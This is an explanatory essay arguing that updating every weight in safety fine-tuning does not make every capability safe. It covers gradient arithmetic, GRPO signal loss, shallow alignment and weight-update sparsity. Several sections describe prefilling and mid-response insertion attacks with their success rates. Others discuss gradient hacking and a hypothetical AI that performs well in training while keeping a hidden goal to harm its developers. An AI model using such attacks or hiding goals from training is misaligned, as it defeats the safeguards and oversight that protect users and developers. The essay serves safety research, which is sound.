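# Why gradient updates that reach every parameter do not amount to safety coverage

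## The inference from "every weight was trained" to "every capability was made safe"

Developers give a language model safety training so that it will, for example, decline to help with a crime or ask before it deletes a file. They often do this by full fine-tuning, a further round of training in which every adjustable number in the model may change. Being able to change every number does not mean that the training brings everything the model can do under control. Some serious arguments come close to inferring that it does, and training on a narrow set of examples does sometimes change a model's behavior far beyond those examples. The error in the inference is easiest to see in the arithmetic of a single training step.

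### What a training step does

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A large language model has billions of them. Its input is a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), and its output is a probability for every token that could come next. To produce a longer text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the network again.

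Training needs a loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs on some examples lie from the outputs the developers want. In next-token prediction the loss on one token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. If p was 0.5 the loss is about 0.7; if p was 0.01 it is about 4.6. The gradient is the list of rates at which the loss changes as each parameter changes, with one entry per parameter. Write θ for the whole list of parameters, L(θ) for the average loss over a small batch of examples, and η for the step size. One step of gradient descent is then

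θ(new) = θ(old) − η · ∇L(θ(old))

where ∇L is the gradient. Each parameter moves against its own entry, a long way if the loss is sensitive to it and hardly at all if it is not. The software obtains all the entries in one backward pass through the network, draws another batch, and repeats the step many thousands of times. The only things that go into L are the examples in the batch, the model's outputs on them, and the formula that scores those outputs.

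A modern model goes through several rounds of training. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token over an enormous body of text and gains nearly all of its knowledge and skill. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on a much smaller set of examples that pair a request with a good response, including refusals of harmful requests. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes several responses to a prompt and people say which they prefer. A second network learns to predict those preferences as a score, and further training makes high-scoring responses more probable. Safety training in the usual sense draws on both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF.

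In full fine-tuning, such a stage may change all of the model's weights. The common alternative is to leave the original weights fixed and train a few added ones. In LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the best-known method of this kind, developers add the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to a weight matrix W, and train only B and A. For a W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA with a rank of 8 adjusts 65,536, or 0.4 per cent as many. Full fine-tuning covers the weights more thoroughly, so it is natural to think of it as the more thorough method.

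### The missing premise

Set out in steps, the inference runs as follows.

1. Full fine-tuning updates every parameter.
2. Parameters implement every capability the model has.
3. Therefore full fine-tuning constrains every capability.

A capability here is something the model can do on a stated set of inputs, even if it normally doesn't. Training has constrained a behaviour if it has made the unsafe form of that behaviour rarer than a stated rate on a stated set of inputs.

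The first premise is roughly right, setting aside how many stored values actually end up different. The second is close to trivial, since a network can implement capabilities only through its weights. Together they show only that the weights behind each capability changed, or may have changed, without establishing the direction or cause of the change. The conclusion also requires that, for each capability, the update to the weights behind it was computed from that capability's own unsafe behaviour. That means the model had an opportunity somewhere in the training data to do the unsafe thing, and the loss was higher for doing it.

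Even this addition may not be enough, because the steps must also be large and numerous enough to make the unsafe behaviour rare, and later steps must not undo them. In another respect it is stricter than necessary, since training against one unsafe behaviour can suppress a related one that appeared in no example. But relying on that effect requires evidence about how the effects of training spread, which the number of weights trained does not provide.

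Suppose a company fine-tunes all the weights of an assistant on chat conversations. In one example, a user requests an email that impersonates a bank, and the target response is a polite refusal. Training makes that refusal more likely, using a gradient with an entry for every weight, and after enough steps the assistant reliably refuses similar requests. The company then connects the same model to a mailbox and a web browser, and a user asks it to send everyone on a contact list an "account verification" notice with a link. The input now contains tool descriptions, the contents of a file and perhaps the text of a web page, and the output that matters is a structured command to send a message. No term in the loss compared a harmful command of this sort with a harmless alternative. The assistant may still refuse, if what it learned in chat carries over, or it may send the emails. The company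 would have to test it to find out, because knowing that every weight was trained doesn't help predict the result.

### Weights that can change, weights that did change, behaviour under constraint

People who make the inference tend to conflate three different facts. The first is that training *can* change a weight, which anyone can check in the training run's configuration. The second is that training *did* change a weight, which one can check by comparing two saved copies of the model. Both concern the reach of the training, meaning the set of parameters that a procedure can change or does change. The third is that training *constrained a behaviour*. This is a fact about the model's outputs on some set of inputs, and one establishes it by testing the model on those inputs or, in rare cases, by proof.

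A model with two weights is enough to show that training every weight does not make every capability safe. Its input is a pair of numbers (x₁, x₂), and its output is a compliance score, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The model complies with a harmful request if the score is above zero and refuses otherwise. The weights start at w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1. There are three harmful requests, but training samples only the first. The loss is half the squared score, so it is lowest when the score is zero.

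On that first request, (1, 1), the score is 3. The gradient is the score times the input, which gives 3 for each weight. One step of size 0.5 subtracts 1.5 from both, leaving w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = −0.5. Suppose that a second developer instead holds w₂ fixed and trains only w₁, with a step of size 1. That leaves w₁ = −1 and w₂ = 1. The scores come out like this:

| Harmful request | Input | Before training | Both weights trained | Only w₁ trained |
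|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat request, in the training data | (1, 1) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Tool request, not in the data | (1, −1) | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Another chat request, not in the data | (1, 2) | 4 | −0.5 | 1 |

In the first developer's run, every weight changed by the same large amount, but the model's score on the tool request stayed exactly the same because the two changes cancel on that input. The model went from complying with the second chat request, which training also never sampled, to refusing it. The second developer trained half as many weights and got a model that refuses the tool request but still complies with the second chat request.

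The numbers were chosen to come out neatly, and a real network is nonlinear, with billions of weights and thousands of training steps. The example therefore doesn't show how often an unsafe behaviour survives full fine-tuning in practice. It does show that the inference is logically invalid, and that the converse is too, since a procedure that trains few weights can constrain something that a procedure training more weights leaves alone. This shouldn't be too surprising with LoRA, because its few added weights alter the computation that every input passes through.

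### Gradient hacking and the weights that cannot hide

*Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023), an essay by Beren Millidge from the AI safety company Conjecture, starts from the same observation about gradients but makes a much better argument than the bare inference. A gradient hacker is a hypothetical subnetwork that steers the gradients so that training moves the whole network towards the subnetwork's own objective and away from a low loss. Millidge argues that under an ideal form of gradient descent, a gradient hacker probably could not form, or could not last long.

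His reasoning relies on the backward pass. Suppose a subnetwork H interferes with another part of the network, X, and makes it produce a wrong output, which raises the loss. The backward pass then computes the sensitivity of the loss to every weight along the path from H to the output, and the next step adjusts all of them at once. It degrades H's internal circuitry, its input connections and its connections to X. It also alters X so that H affects it less and X has less influence on the output. H can't protect any of these weights, because the step adjusts each one according to the loss's sensitivity to that weight, whatever the rest of the network is doing.

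For a related reason, a tripwire that made the loss shoot up at any change to a subnetwork would not protect it from gradient descent. The gradient contains only the slope at the present point and no information about a sharp rise nearby, so the step goes ahead and later steps repair the damage. Gradient descent in its ideal form also keeps no record of which subnetworks lowered the loss in the past, so having done so gives a subnetwork no protection. Millidge contrasts this with genetic algorithms, which accept changes that lower the loss overall without following the steepest route down. Under a method like that, a harmful part can persist because it is paired with a useful one.

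Millidge's essay, published by Conjecture, limits its argument to supervised and self-supervised learning on independent, identically distributed data, where each example is a fresh draw from one fixed source and the model's outputs don't affect what it trains on next. Millidge says that reinforcement learning opens another route, since a model that helps generate its own training data could steer that data. RLHF trains a model on responses it generates, so the essay's argument does not cover this standard part of safety training.

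Millidge also lists ways in which real training departs from the ideal. Engineers cap very large gradients and average over batches, where effects on different examples can cancel, and some architectures contain points that gradients do not cross. In a very flat region of the loss, a gradient hacker might survive an entire training run. One could add that most optimisers keep running averages of past gradients, so they are not strictly without memory. Redundancy is another possible loophole. If either of two subnetworks can spoil the output alone, a small change to one barely alters the loss, and the gradients for the weights in both may be close to zero, although some signal probably remains in a continuous network. Millidge's evidence is mainly that he tried to build toy gradient hackers by hand and failed, and he allows that a more inventive person might succeed.

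Even if he is right about all of it, his argument concerns gradient hackers, and he does not offer it as a claim about safety coverage, the share of some stated set of inputs, behaviours or representations over which training has constrained the model. He writes that gradient descent dismantles a circuit "if a parameter is contributing to the loss". A gradient hacker meets this condition by definition, since it pushes the loss up during training. The ability to send fraudulent emails through a tool does not meet it in a model that trains on chat refusals. No example calls on that ability, so it adds no error for the gradient to correct. Its weights may move a good deal, because they probably serve other purposes too, but those other purposes determine the direction. Such a capability can survive without being shielded from the gradient. In the two-weight model, both weights were fully exposed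 to the gradient, and the unsafe response to the tool request did not change.

### The white-box argument

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope make a bolder claim in their essay *AI is easy to control* (2023), which calls AI systems "white boxes", in contrast to human brains. They mean that a developer can compute how each weight affects the loss and adjust it accordingly, even without knowing what the weight does, whereas parents and teachers can only work on a child's brain from outside. They suggest that with the same kind of access to a brain, one could calculate the exact changes to its synapses that would produce a desired change in behaviour. Some readers have wrongly taken the term "white boxes" as a claim that we understand what goes on inside a network.

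From this, "AI is easy to control" concludes, in a passage quoted by the critical reply *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*, that gradient descent would make an AI less likely to secretly plan to kill its developers, because training could dismantle the circuitry behind the plot and reuse it to improve performance. Unlike Millidge's argument, this one also covers behaviour that doesn't worsen the loss. It assumes that a circuit with no use in training takes up capacity, which gradient descent tends to repurpose for something more useful. If that pressure were strong and general, it would partly supply the missing premise.

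The critic answers that gradient descent improves whatever produces a good score, and that a model can produce a good score while pursuing any of a wide range of goals. If a capable system wants something unrelated to human welfare and understands that it has to do well in training for now, gradient descent will improve its ability to do well. It has no particular tendency to change the goal, since the goal makes no difference to the score. The critic writes that we know of no loss function that "trains away parameters that in the future might plan to kill us". The reply is explicitly about superintelligent systems, and the critic expects developers to shape weaker ones fairly easily through rewards, which limits how much one can take from the argument. Still, the logical point does not seem to depend on superintelligence. Two models that behave identically on every training example have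 the same loss, however differently they would behave elsewhere.

The pressure towards reuse that Belrose and Pope describe is a real consideration, but it applies only to circuitry that serves the plot and nothing else. Planning, modelling what other people believe and withholding information are all useful for ordinary tasks, such as writing a novel or negotiating a price, so we should expect training to preserve them. The plotting model may differ from the harmless one only slightly, in when it uses those skills.

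Calculating the "precise modifications" requires a way to score the desired behaviour, and many different behaviours are consistent with any finite set of scored examples. The comparison with brains also raises a difficulty, because people can harbour a wish for years without acting on it, and millions of intervening thoughts do not necessarily erase it. This may be because brains learn by a cruder rule than gradient descent, in which case the example has little bearing on language models. It would be more relevant to future systems that learn continually and from reward, as brains do, and an argument based on the training of present language models does not automatically extend to those systems.

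Neither side disputes that the gradient has an entry for every weight, or that developers can adjust any weight. They disagree about whether a hidden disposition raises the model's loss on the training examples, and counting weights cannot settle that.

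## The training signal comes only from sampled inputs and tokens

### An average over the training distribution

The developer in the two-weight example scored one request out of three, and the whole update followed from that request. A language model's loss works in the same way on a larger scale. The batch loss estimates an average over the training distribution, meaning the inputs that training samples, with their frequencies. If p(x) is the frequency of example x and ℓ(x; θ) is the loss on it, then

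L(θ) = Σ p(x) · ℓ(x; θ)

∇L(θ) = Σ p(x) · ∇ℓ(x; θ)

where the sums run over every possible example. An example with p(x) = 0 contributes nothing. Its own gradient may have a large entry for each of several billion parameters, but the formula multiplies all of them by zero. Training more parameters adds entries to each term of the sum without adding any terms. (The update from other examples can still change the output on x, which is a separate matter for a later section.)

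Supervised fine-tuning draws its examples from a fixed dataset, whereas reinforcement learning samples prompts and then samples responses from the current model. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, writes the reinforcement learning objective as an average over both. Each response is therefore weighted by the frequency of its prompt times the probability that the current model gives it. Developers choose the prompts, but the model's existing behaviour determines which responses get a score. If a response becomes less likely during training, its weight in this average also falls.

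The emails in the earlier mailbox example had no weight because no training prompt included tools. Even if the company adds such prompts, it may still get no signal about the emails.

### Rare acts

Suppose the model issues the harmful command, which sends the fraudulent emails, in 1 of every 10,000 samples on these prompts. If a training run draws 1,000 samples, the probability that none contains the command is 0.9999 to the power 1,000, or about 0.905, so roughly nine runs out of ten would give the loss no harmful command to penalise. With 10,000 samples the probability of a miss is still 37 per cent, and the company would need about 30,000 to reduce it to 5 per cent. The exact average includes the harmful command with a weight of 1 in 10,000, but a training run only estimates that average from samples. If users then send a million such requests, we should expect about a hundred harmful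 commands.

The same formula appears in work on mathematical reasoning, where the rare event is a correct answer. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) note in *ExTra* that if each attempt succeeds with probability p, all K attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^K, and the first success takes 1/p attempts on average. On problems their model never solved, they restarted generation from a promising partial solution, where success was more likely. Developers could likewise train against a rare unsafe act by starting the model partway into it. This changes the samples used in training but not the number of trained parameters.

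### Equal scores

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a widely used reinforcement learning method for language models. For each prompt the model writes a group of answers, each answer gets a reward, and the method compares every reward with the rest of its group. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) gives the resulting "advantage" of answer i as

A(i) = (r(i) − mean) / (standard deviation + ε)

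where r(i) is the reward and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A positive advantage makes the tokens of that answer more probable, and a negative one makes them less probable. With eight answers, a reward of 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one, and ε small enough to ignore, the arithmetic comes out like this:

| Group of eight | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of each safe answer | Advantage of each unsafe answer |
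|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 safe, 4 unsafe | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 safe, 1 unsafe | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 safe | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 8 unsafe | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

If one of eight sampled answers is unsafe and the rest are safe, the update strongly lowers the unsafe answer's probability. If all eight are unsafe, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Without ε the fraction would be 0/0, and *SCOPE-RL* (2026) follows the usual convention of setting it to zero. Hu and colleagues prove that the reward part of the objective is then constant for that group, so its gradient is zero for every parameter. Only other prompts in the batch can still change the weights in that step.

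The problem is worse when the unsafe act is rare. If its probability is 1 in 10,000, only about one in 1,250 groups of eight contains both safe and unsafe answers, compared with more than 99 per cent of groups at a probability of one half. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) shows that, for yes-or-no rewards, the signal is strongest at one half because the variance p(1 − p) peaks there. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this as a natural curriculum that concentrates learning on prompts at the edge of the model's ability. That is reasonable in mathematics but less reassuring in safety training, where a prompt on which the model is reliably unsafe yields as little signal as one on which it is reliably safe.

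Exact ties are less common when the reward comes from a learned scoring network, which can give eight harmful answers eight slightly different scores. GRPO then divides these small differences by a small standard deviation and gets advantages of ordinary size. This produces a gradient, but it favours whichever harmful answer the network happened to score slightly higher.

Many GRPO runs also include a penalty that grows with the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, a measure of how far the model's token probabilities are from those of a fixed reference model, usually a copy saved before this stage of training. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* estimates the divergence at each token as r − log r − 1, where r is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the current model's. If the two probabilities are equal, r is 1, and the estimate and its slope are both zero. If the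 current model gives a token 0.5 and the reference gives it 0.25, the estimate is about 0.19, and the penalty favors lowering the current model's probability toward 0.25.

When all eight rewards are equal, only the KL penalty's pull towards the reference model remains. It can change every weight, but it carries no information about harm. If the reference model was unsafe on the prompt, the penalty pulls towards unsafe behaviour. Some implementations instead subtract the penalty from each answer's reward before the comparison. *ARES* (2025) contrasts this option with the separate penalty term. Equal rewards can then become unequal totals, and the advantages reflect how far each answer strayed from the reference. Hu and colleagues set the KL coefficient to zero in their experiments, so plain GRPO with their settings gives no gradient for a group with equal rewards.

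### When little error remains

The signal also weakens as training succeeds. The gradient of the next-token loss, −log p, with respect to the token's logit (the raw score that the network converts into a probability) is −(1 − p). Its size is 0.5 when p = 0.5 and 0.001 when p = 0.999. GRPO's signal weakens too, because it comes from differences in reward between responses in the same group. When 1 in 1,000 responses is unsafe, fewer than 1 per cent of groups of eight contain both safe and unsafe responses.

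This is fine on the sampled cases, since a model that already refuses needs no further correction. But the same gradients were the only source of incidental effects on cases outside the sample. In the two-weight model, the first step brings the chat score to zero. The gradient is then zero for both weights, so further steps would not change the score for the tool request. Real training seldom reaches a gradient of exactly zero, and a long run at low loss can keep changing a model, but the direction of those changes still comes from the sampled cases.

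### The first few tokens of a refusal

A language model predicts one token at a time, so the training loss on a response is a sum over its positions. The training distribution is therefore a distribution over contexts, each consisting of a prompt and a partial response. "How do I build a bomb?" followed by the beginning of a refusal is one context, and the same question followed by the beginning of a set of instructions is another. A dataset of ordinary refusals includes only contexts like the first.

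In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) measured how much alignment training changed models' predictions at each token of a harmful answer. They used a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo to generate a harmful answer to each of 330 harmful instructions, then fed these answers to the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. The KL divergence between the chat model's predictions and the base model's was much higher over the first few tokens than later on, a pattern they called shallow safety alignment.

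Starting a response with a short refusal prevents most harmful output, even in a model without safety training. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful responses to 68.6 per cent of the instructions. When the researchers forced its response to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1 per cent, and for Gemma-7B it fell from 85.4 to 1.0. Both models had already learned in pretraining that text which opens with a refusal usually goes on refusing, so safety training only had to make that opening likely. The chat version of Llama-2-7B gave no harmful responses in ordinary use, but it was vulnerable to a prefilling attack, in which the researchers supplied the first tokens of a harmful answer. It then produced harmful content 42.1 per cent of the time when given five tokens and 57.0 per cent when given 40.

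Qi and colleagues attribute the pattern to which responses appear in training. People who write example responses have no reason to write a harmful opening followed by a refusal. In RLHF the model generates its own responses, and once it nearly always opens with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful opening for training to penalize. This is the same problem as with rare acts, except that safety training itself makes the act rare. As an extreme case, they imagine a model that assigns a probability of 0 to the first harmful token and, given that token, a probability of 1 to the rest of the harmful answer. The whole answer has a probability of 0, so the model looks perfectly safe until somebody supplies the first token.

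Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate scoring network, is a partial exception. Its rejected response is often a harmful answer, so harmful contexts enter the loss. But the loss depends on the probability of the whole response, and training can lower that probability by making only the first few tokens less likely.

### Incomplete learning at later positions

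The pattern also appears in models newer than Llama-2, which dates from 2023. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared the base model Llama-3.1-8B with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on harmful prompts with adversarial openings and on harmless instructions. They counted "base-favoured" tokens, to which the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does. In harmful contexts they found about 45 at the first few positions and 35 from the fifteenth onwards, compared with 30 and 25 in harmless contexts. The KL divergence between the base and aligned models also fell along the response, from about 1.8 to about 0.5 in their Llama-3.1-8B measurements.

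They interpret the remaining base-favoured tokens as places where safety training was incomplete. The count alone is weak evidence for this. Each model's probabilities sum to one, so wherever the two models differ, some tokens must be base-favoured, and a position that training had not changed would have none. The most frequent base-favoured tokens were an end-of-text marker, brackets and line breaks, not harmful words. The instruct model also wasn't trained directly from the base model in the comparison, so some of the difference may be unrelated to safety.

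An intervention provides better evidence for the idea. While Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was generating text, Bach and colleagues lowered the scores of tokens that the base model favoured, in proportion to the gap between the two models. The success rate of a four-token prefilling attack fell from 47.5 to 0.2 per cent, and most scores on general benchmarks moved by only a point or two. The differences between the models at later positions evidently matter for safety, even though most of the tokens involved look innocuous.

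### Why the gradient favours early tokens

Bach and colleagues attribute the pattern to the structure of the loss. They argue that early tokens influence every later prediction, so the weights that produce them receive gradient from many loss terms, while the signal for later tokens weakens over longer chains of dependence. They define a measure of gradient size at each position but do not plot it, so they have not demonstrated the decay. Two other analyses from 2026 give reasons the signal would fade that do not depend on the length of the chain.

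Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, considers training that minimises expected harm plus a KL penalty. He proves that the harm gradient from a position equals the covariance between two quantities: the harm to expect once the model has chosen its token there, and the direction in parameter space that makes that token more likely. A choice between two tokens shows what this means. Let the model pick token A with probability p, and let the expected harm be a after token A and b after token B. The slope of expected harm with respect to A's score is then

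p · (1 − p) · (a − b)

If "Sure" has a probability of 0.2 and leads to harm of 0.9, and "Sorry" leads to none, the slope is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.144. If, a few tokens after "Sure", two possible phrasings both lead to harm of 0.9, the slope between them is zero. The factor p(1 − p) also accounts for the earlier problems, because it approaches zero when the unsafe token is very rare or nearly certain.

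Young concludes from this that positions after the point where harm is settled get no reward gradient, and that standard objectives cannot produce deep alignment however well one optimises them. The theorem assumes that nothing the model writes after that point affects the harm score. Later positions do get a signal if the scorer gives partial credit for stopping midway and the model sometimes stops. If the model never stops, no sampled response earns that credit. Young points out that behaviour can still change at positions that get no reward gradient, because all positions share the same weights and an update driven by early tokens also shifts later predictions. He argues that this shift is unrelated to harm, and predicts that the model's chance of recovering from a harmful opening stays near the base model's.

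In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion for supervised fine-tuning and DPO, based on saturation. Once a refusal is under way, the base model can already predict how it will continue, so there is little error to correct at later positions. Their proof assumes that the base model's probability for the next token gets arbitrarily close to 1. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability rose sharply after the first few tokens but levelled off around 0.5, which they call a soft version of the assumption. A probability of 0.5 still leaves substantial error to correct, so saturation seems to weaken the signal at later tokens rather than remove it.

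The training data may contribute as well. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (a different group from the one that named shallow alignment) found that what distinguishes preferred responses from rejected ones is often in their early tokens.

### Training on later tokens

If the gap comes from contexts that training never sampled, adding those contexts should narrow it, and in experiments it does. Qi and colleagues built 256 "safety recovery examples", each with a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. In half of the training draws, the refusal came directly after the request. In the rest, it came after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer, so the text switched to a refusal mid-sentence. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on these examples together with ordinary requests. The success rate of the five-token prefilling attack fell from 42.1 to 2.8 per cent,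 and that of the 40-token attack from 57.0 to 4.5. The success rate of an attack that appends an optimised string of characters to the request also fell, from 65.6 to 19.0 per cent on one benchmark. The model's win rate in a test of general helpfulness slipped from 51.8 to 49.5 per cent.

Lyu and colleagues then tested how far such a repair extends. Their attack leaves the beginning of a refusal in place and inserts a piece of a harmful answer partway through it. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further in three ways, with the following attack success rates in per cent:

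| Further training | Harmful opening, 25 tokens | Harmful opening, 100 tokens | Harmful insertion, 25 tokens | Harmful insertion, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals straight after the request | 75.3 | 84.3 | 76.6 | 85.8 |
| Refusals after a harmful opening | 3.8 | 20.9 | 18.4 | 34.3 |
| Refusals after a harmful insertion | 6.5 | 21.2 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

More training on ordinary refusals left the model highly vulnerable to both attacks. Training on harmful openings helped a great deal against openings and noticeably less against insertions. Because that training had not sampled any insertions, the smaller improvement shows that training can sometimes affect contexts that have no weight in the loss. In every row, attacks with 100 tokens worked better than attacks with 25, and both repairs had used harmful text 50 tokens long.

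Bach and colleagues instead trained their decoding intervention into the weights, penalising base-favoured tokens in 330 harmful examples. The success rate of prefilling attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat fell from 23.0 to 0.5 per cent, hardly better than the 0.8 per cent they measured for recovery examples. The rate fell from 90.1 to 14.8 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 96.1 to 16.4 per cent on Qwen-3-8B-Instruct, but only from 85.9 to 44.3 per cent on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. They claim a reduction of 96 to 98 per cent across model families, but these figures amount to between 48 and 98 per cent.

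Young's theory supports the same conclusion. He adds a penalty for failing to recover after a harmful opening, which creates a gradient at every position those openings cover. In his idealised solution, the penalty adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of recovery. Adding 3 would raise a 1 per cent chance of recovery to about 17 per cent. Where the base model almost never recovers, the penalty would have to be very large to make recovery likely.

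Other training schemes also have effects deep into a response. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), staged training lowered the log-probability of unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 by an average of 9.0 relative to the unaligned model, compared with 3.3 for the baseline. If those are natural logarithms, the typical unsafe token became about 8,000 times less likely under staged training and 27 times less likely under the baseline. Even the baseline figure is hard to reconcile with the strongest versions of the shallow alignment claim, which hold that later positions hardly change.

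*ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes current safety alignment as shallow, and it shifts where alignment changes the response. Its model assesses the request before deciding how to reply. The difference between the aligned and unaligned models spreads across the assessment, peaks near the decision and fades afterwards. This protects against an attacker who supplies the first few words. But when the researchers overwrote the decision, the reply became safer or less safe to match, so its safety still depends a good deal on one part of the response.

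## Which weights a full fine-tuning run changes

Whether full fine-tuning updates every parameter is easy to check against saved models. Developers usually keep the same weights at two levels of numerical precision. Fine-tuning changes nearly every weight in the higher-precision copy but leaves some in the lower-precision copy unchanged.

### Weights that a batch leaves alone

Some parameters get a gradient of exactly zero from a batch because they were not used to compute its outputs. A language model's first layer is a table with one row of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. The model looks up the rows for the tokens in its input. If a token appears nowhere in the batch, the loss does not depend on its row, so the gradient for that row is zero. For example, if the vocabulary includes a token that opens a tool command, training on chat examples without tools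 never looks up that token's row.

Some models also use the same table at the output, where each row helps compute its token's logit. In those models, an absent token's row does get a gradient, because every logit affects the probabilities. The slope of −log p with respect to the absent token's logit equals the probability the model gave that token, which may be one in a million. The update makes the token slightly less likely in the batch's contexts, which here are all chats.

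In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain a set of alternative subnetworks, called experts, and a small network called a router picks a few of them for each token. An expert gets no gradient if the router doesn't pick it for any token in the batch, but with large batches nearly all experts get one. In *SparseRL-Sync*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tracked the expert weight matrices of a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters through ten rounds of reinforcement learning updates. They counted a matrix as changed if even one of its entries changed. About 98 per cent of the matrices changed in every round, and only 14, or 0.5 per cent, never changed.

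Inactive units have a similar effect on a smaller scale. A unit with the ReLU activation function outputs zero when its input is negative, and its slope there is also zero. If its input is negative on every token in the batch, the weights into the unit get no gradient because the slope is zero, and the weights out of it get none because their gradient is proportional to the unit's output. Most current language models use smoother activation functions, which tend to produce very small gradients instead of exact zeros.

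Together, these cases are a small exception. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) trained models on mathematics problems with GRPO and found that about 99 per cent of parameters had a non-zero gradient at each step.

### Weight decay and momentum

A weight can also change without any gradient from the current batch. Most developers of language models use AdamW, an optimiser (a rule for turning gradients into updates) that keeps two running averages for each weight w: m, of its recent gradients, and v, of their squares. Apart from a correction for the first steps of training, the update is

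w(new) = w(old) − η · m / (√v + ε) − η · λ · w(old)

The last term, weight decay, moves each weight towards zero by a fixed fraction, ηλ, of its current value, regardless of the examples, outputs or scores. With a learning rate η of 0.000003 and a λ of 0.1, every weight shrinks by three ten-millionths of its size at each step. Unless the developers exempt some parameters, this includes the embedding row for the tool token and any expert that the router did not select. A step with no gradient would therefore still change every non-zero weight, without teaching the model anything about how to behave.

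With the usual setting, each step keeps nine tenths of the old running average m, so a weight whose gradient drops to zero continues to move for a while in the direction that earlier batches gave it.

### How many stored values change

Reinforcement learning can leave most of a model's weights unchanged, even though dense gradients and weight decay would be expected to change nearly all of them. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) measured update sparsity, the share of parameters whose stored value is the same before and after training, for seven reinforcement learning algorithms (they count DPO as one) and ten models. All the training was full fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5 and 96.0 per cent of the weights unchanged, whereas supervised fine-tuning left only 6 to 15 per cent unchanged.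 In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86.0 per cent of the weights were the same after more than 8,000 training steps.

The changed weights were spread across the layers, with a similar share in nearly every matrix, although layer normalisation parameters, which rescale the activations, hardly changed. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which it acts. The reinforcement learning updates had few non-zero entries, but their rank was on average more than 99 per cent of the maximum. A LoRA update of rank 8 acts in only eight directions but, before rounding, generally changes every entry of the full matrix, so a count of changed entries would make LoRA look like the more thorough method.

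The percentages also depend on what counts as a change. Mukherjee and colleagues treat two values as equal if they differ by no more than 0.00001. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, object that a fixed tolerance is unreliable because computers store small numbers with finer spacing than large ones. A weight of 0.0001 could change by 9 per cent and still count as unchanged. Their test in effect counts a weight as unchanged only if its stored values are exactly equal. They found 36 to 92 per cent of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning and 0.6 to 18.8 per cent after supervised fine-tuning.

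The choice of test can greatly change the reported share of unchanged weights, even for a single model. For DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, Zhu and colleagues report that 53.8 per cent of the weights were unchanged, while Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), using the fixed tolerance, report 77.4 per cent in *Sparsity Curse*. *Sparsity Curse* also lists exceptions to the general pattern, including a supervised model with 60.4 per cent of its weights unchanged and a reinforcement learning model with 46.5 per cent.

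### Training only the changed weights

To test whether the unchanged weights mattered to the training, Mukherjee and colleagues returned to the starting model, froze every weight that had ended the full run unchanged, and repeated the run with the same data and settings. They did this with DPO and with PRIME, a reinforcement learning method for reasoning. The PRIME model trained with frozen weights scored 72.2 per cent on 500 mathematics problems, compared with 69.8 per cent after full fine-tuning. The frozen-weight and full runs produced models with 90.5 per cent of their weights matching under PRIME and 94.0 per cent under DPO.

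These matches are less striking than they sound, because the frozen weights match by construction. If the full PRIME run left 77 per cent of the weights unchanged, as in the released PRIME model, then only about 59 per cent of the trained weights ended up at the same value. All the weights agreed to within 0.0001, but this is a loose tolerance when a single update may be a few millionths. The test scores are better evidence, since they show that freezing most of the model did no harm to what the researchers measured.

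A weight that is unchanged at the end of training may also have changed along the way. In the PRIME run, about 72 per cent of the weights never visibly changed, and another 8 per cent changed and then returned to their starting values.

Training may not need the particular weights it changes. Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026), in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, trained a random 1 per cent of the parameters and matched or exceeded full reinforcement learning across three models and two kinds of task. Different random selections all worked, though they barely overlapped. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, got much weaker results from random selections than from weights chosen for their influence on the model's outputs. Training 0.1 per cent of the weights, chosen this way beforehand, recovered 85 per cent of full training's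 improvement on a mathematics test. The two papers' results for random selections may differ because of the models or learning rates used.

### Rounding

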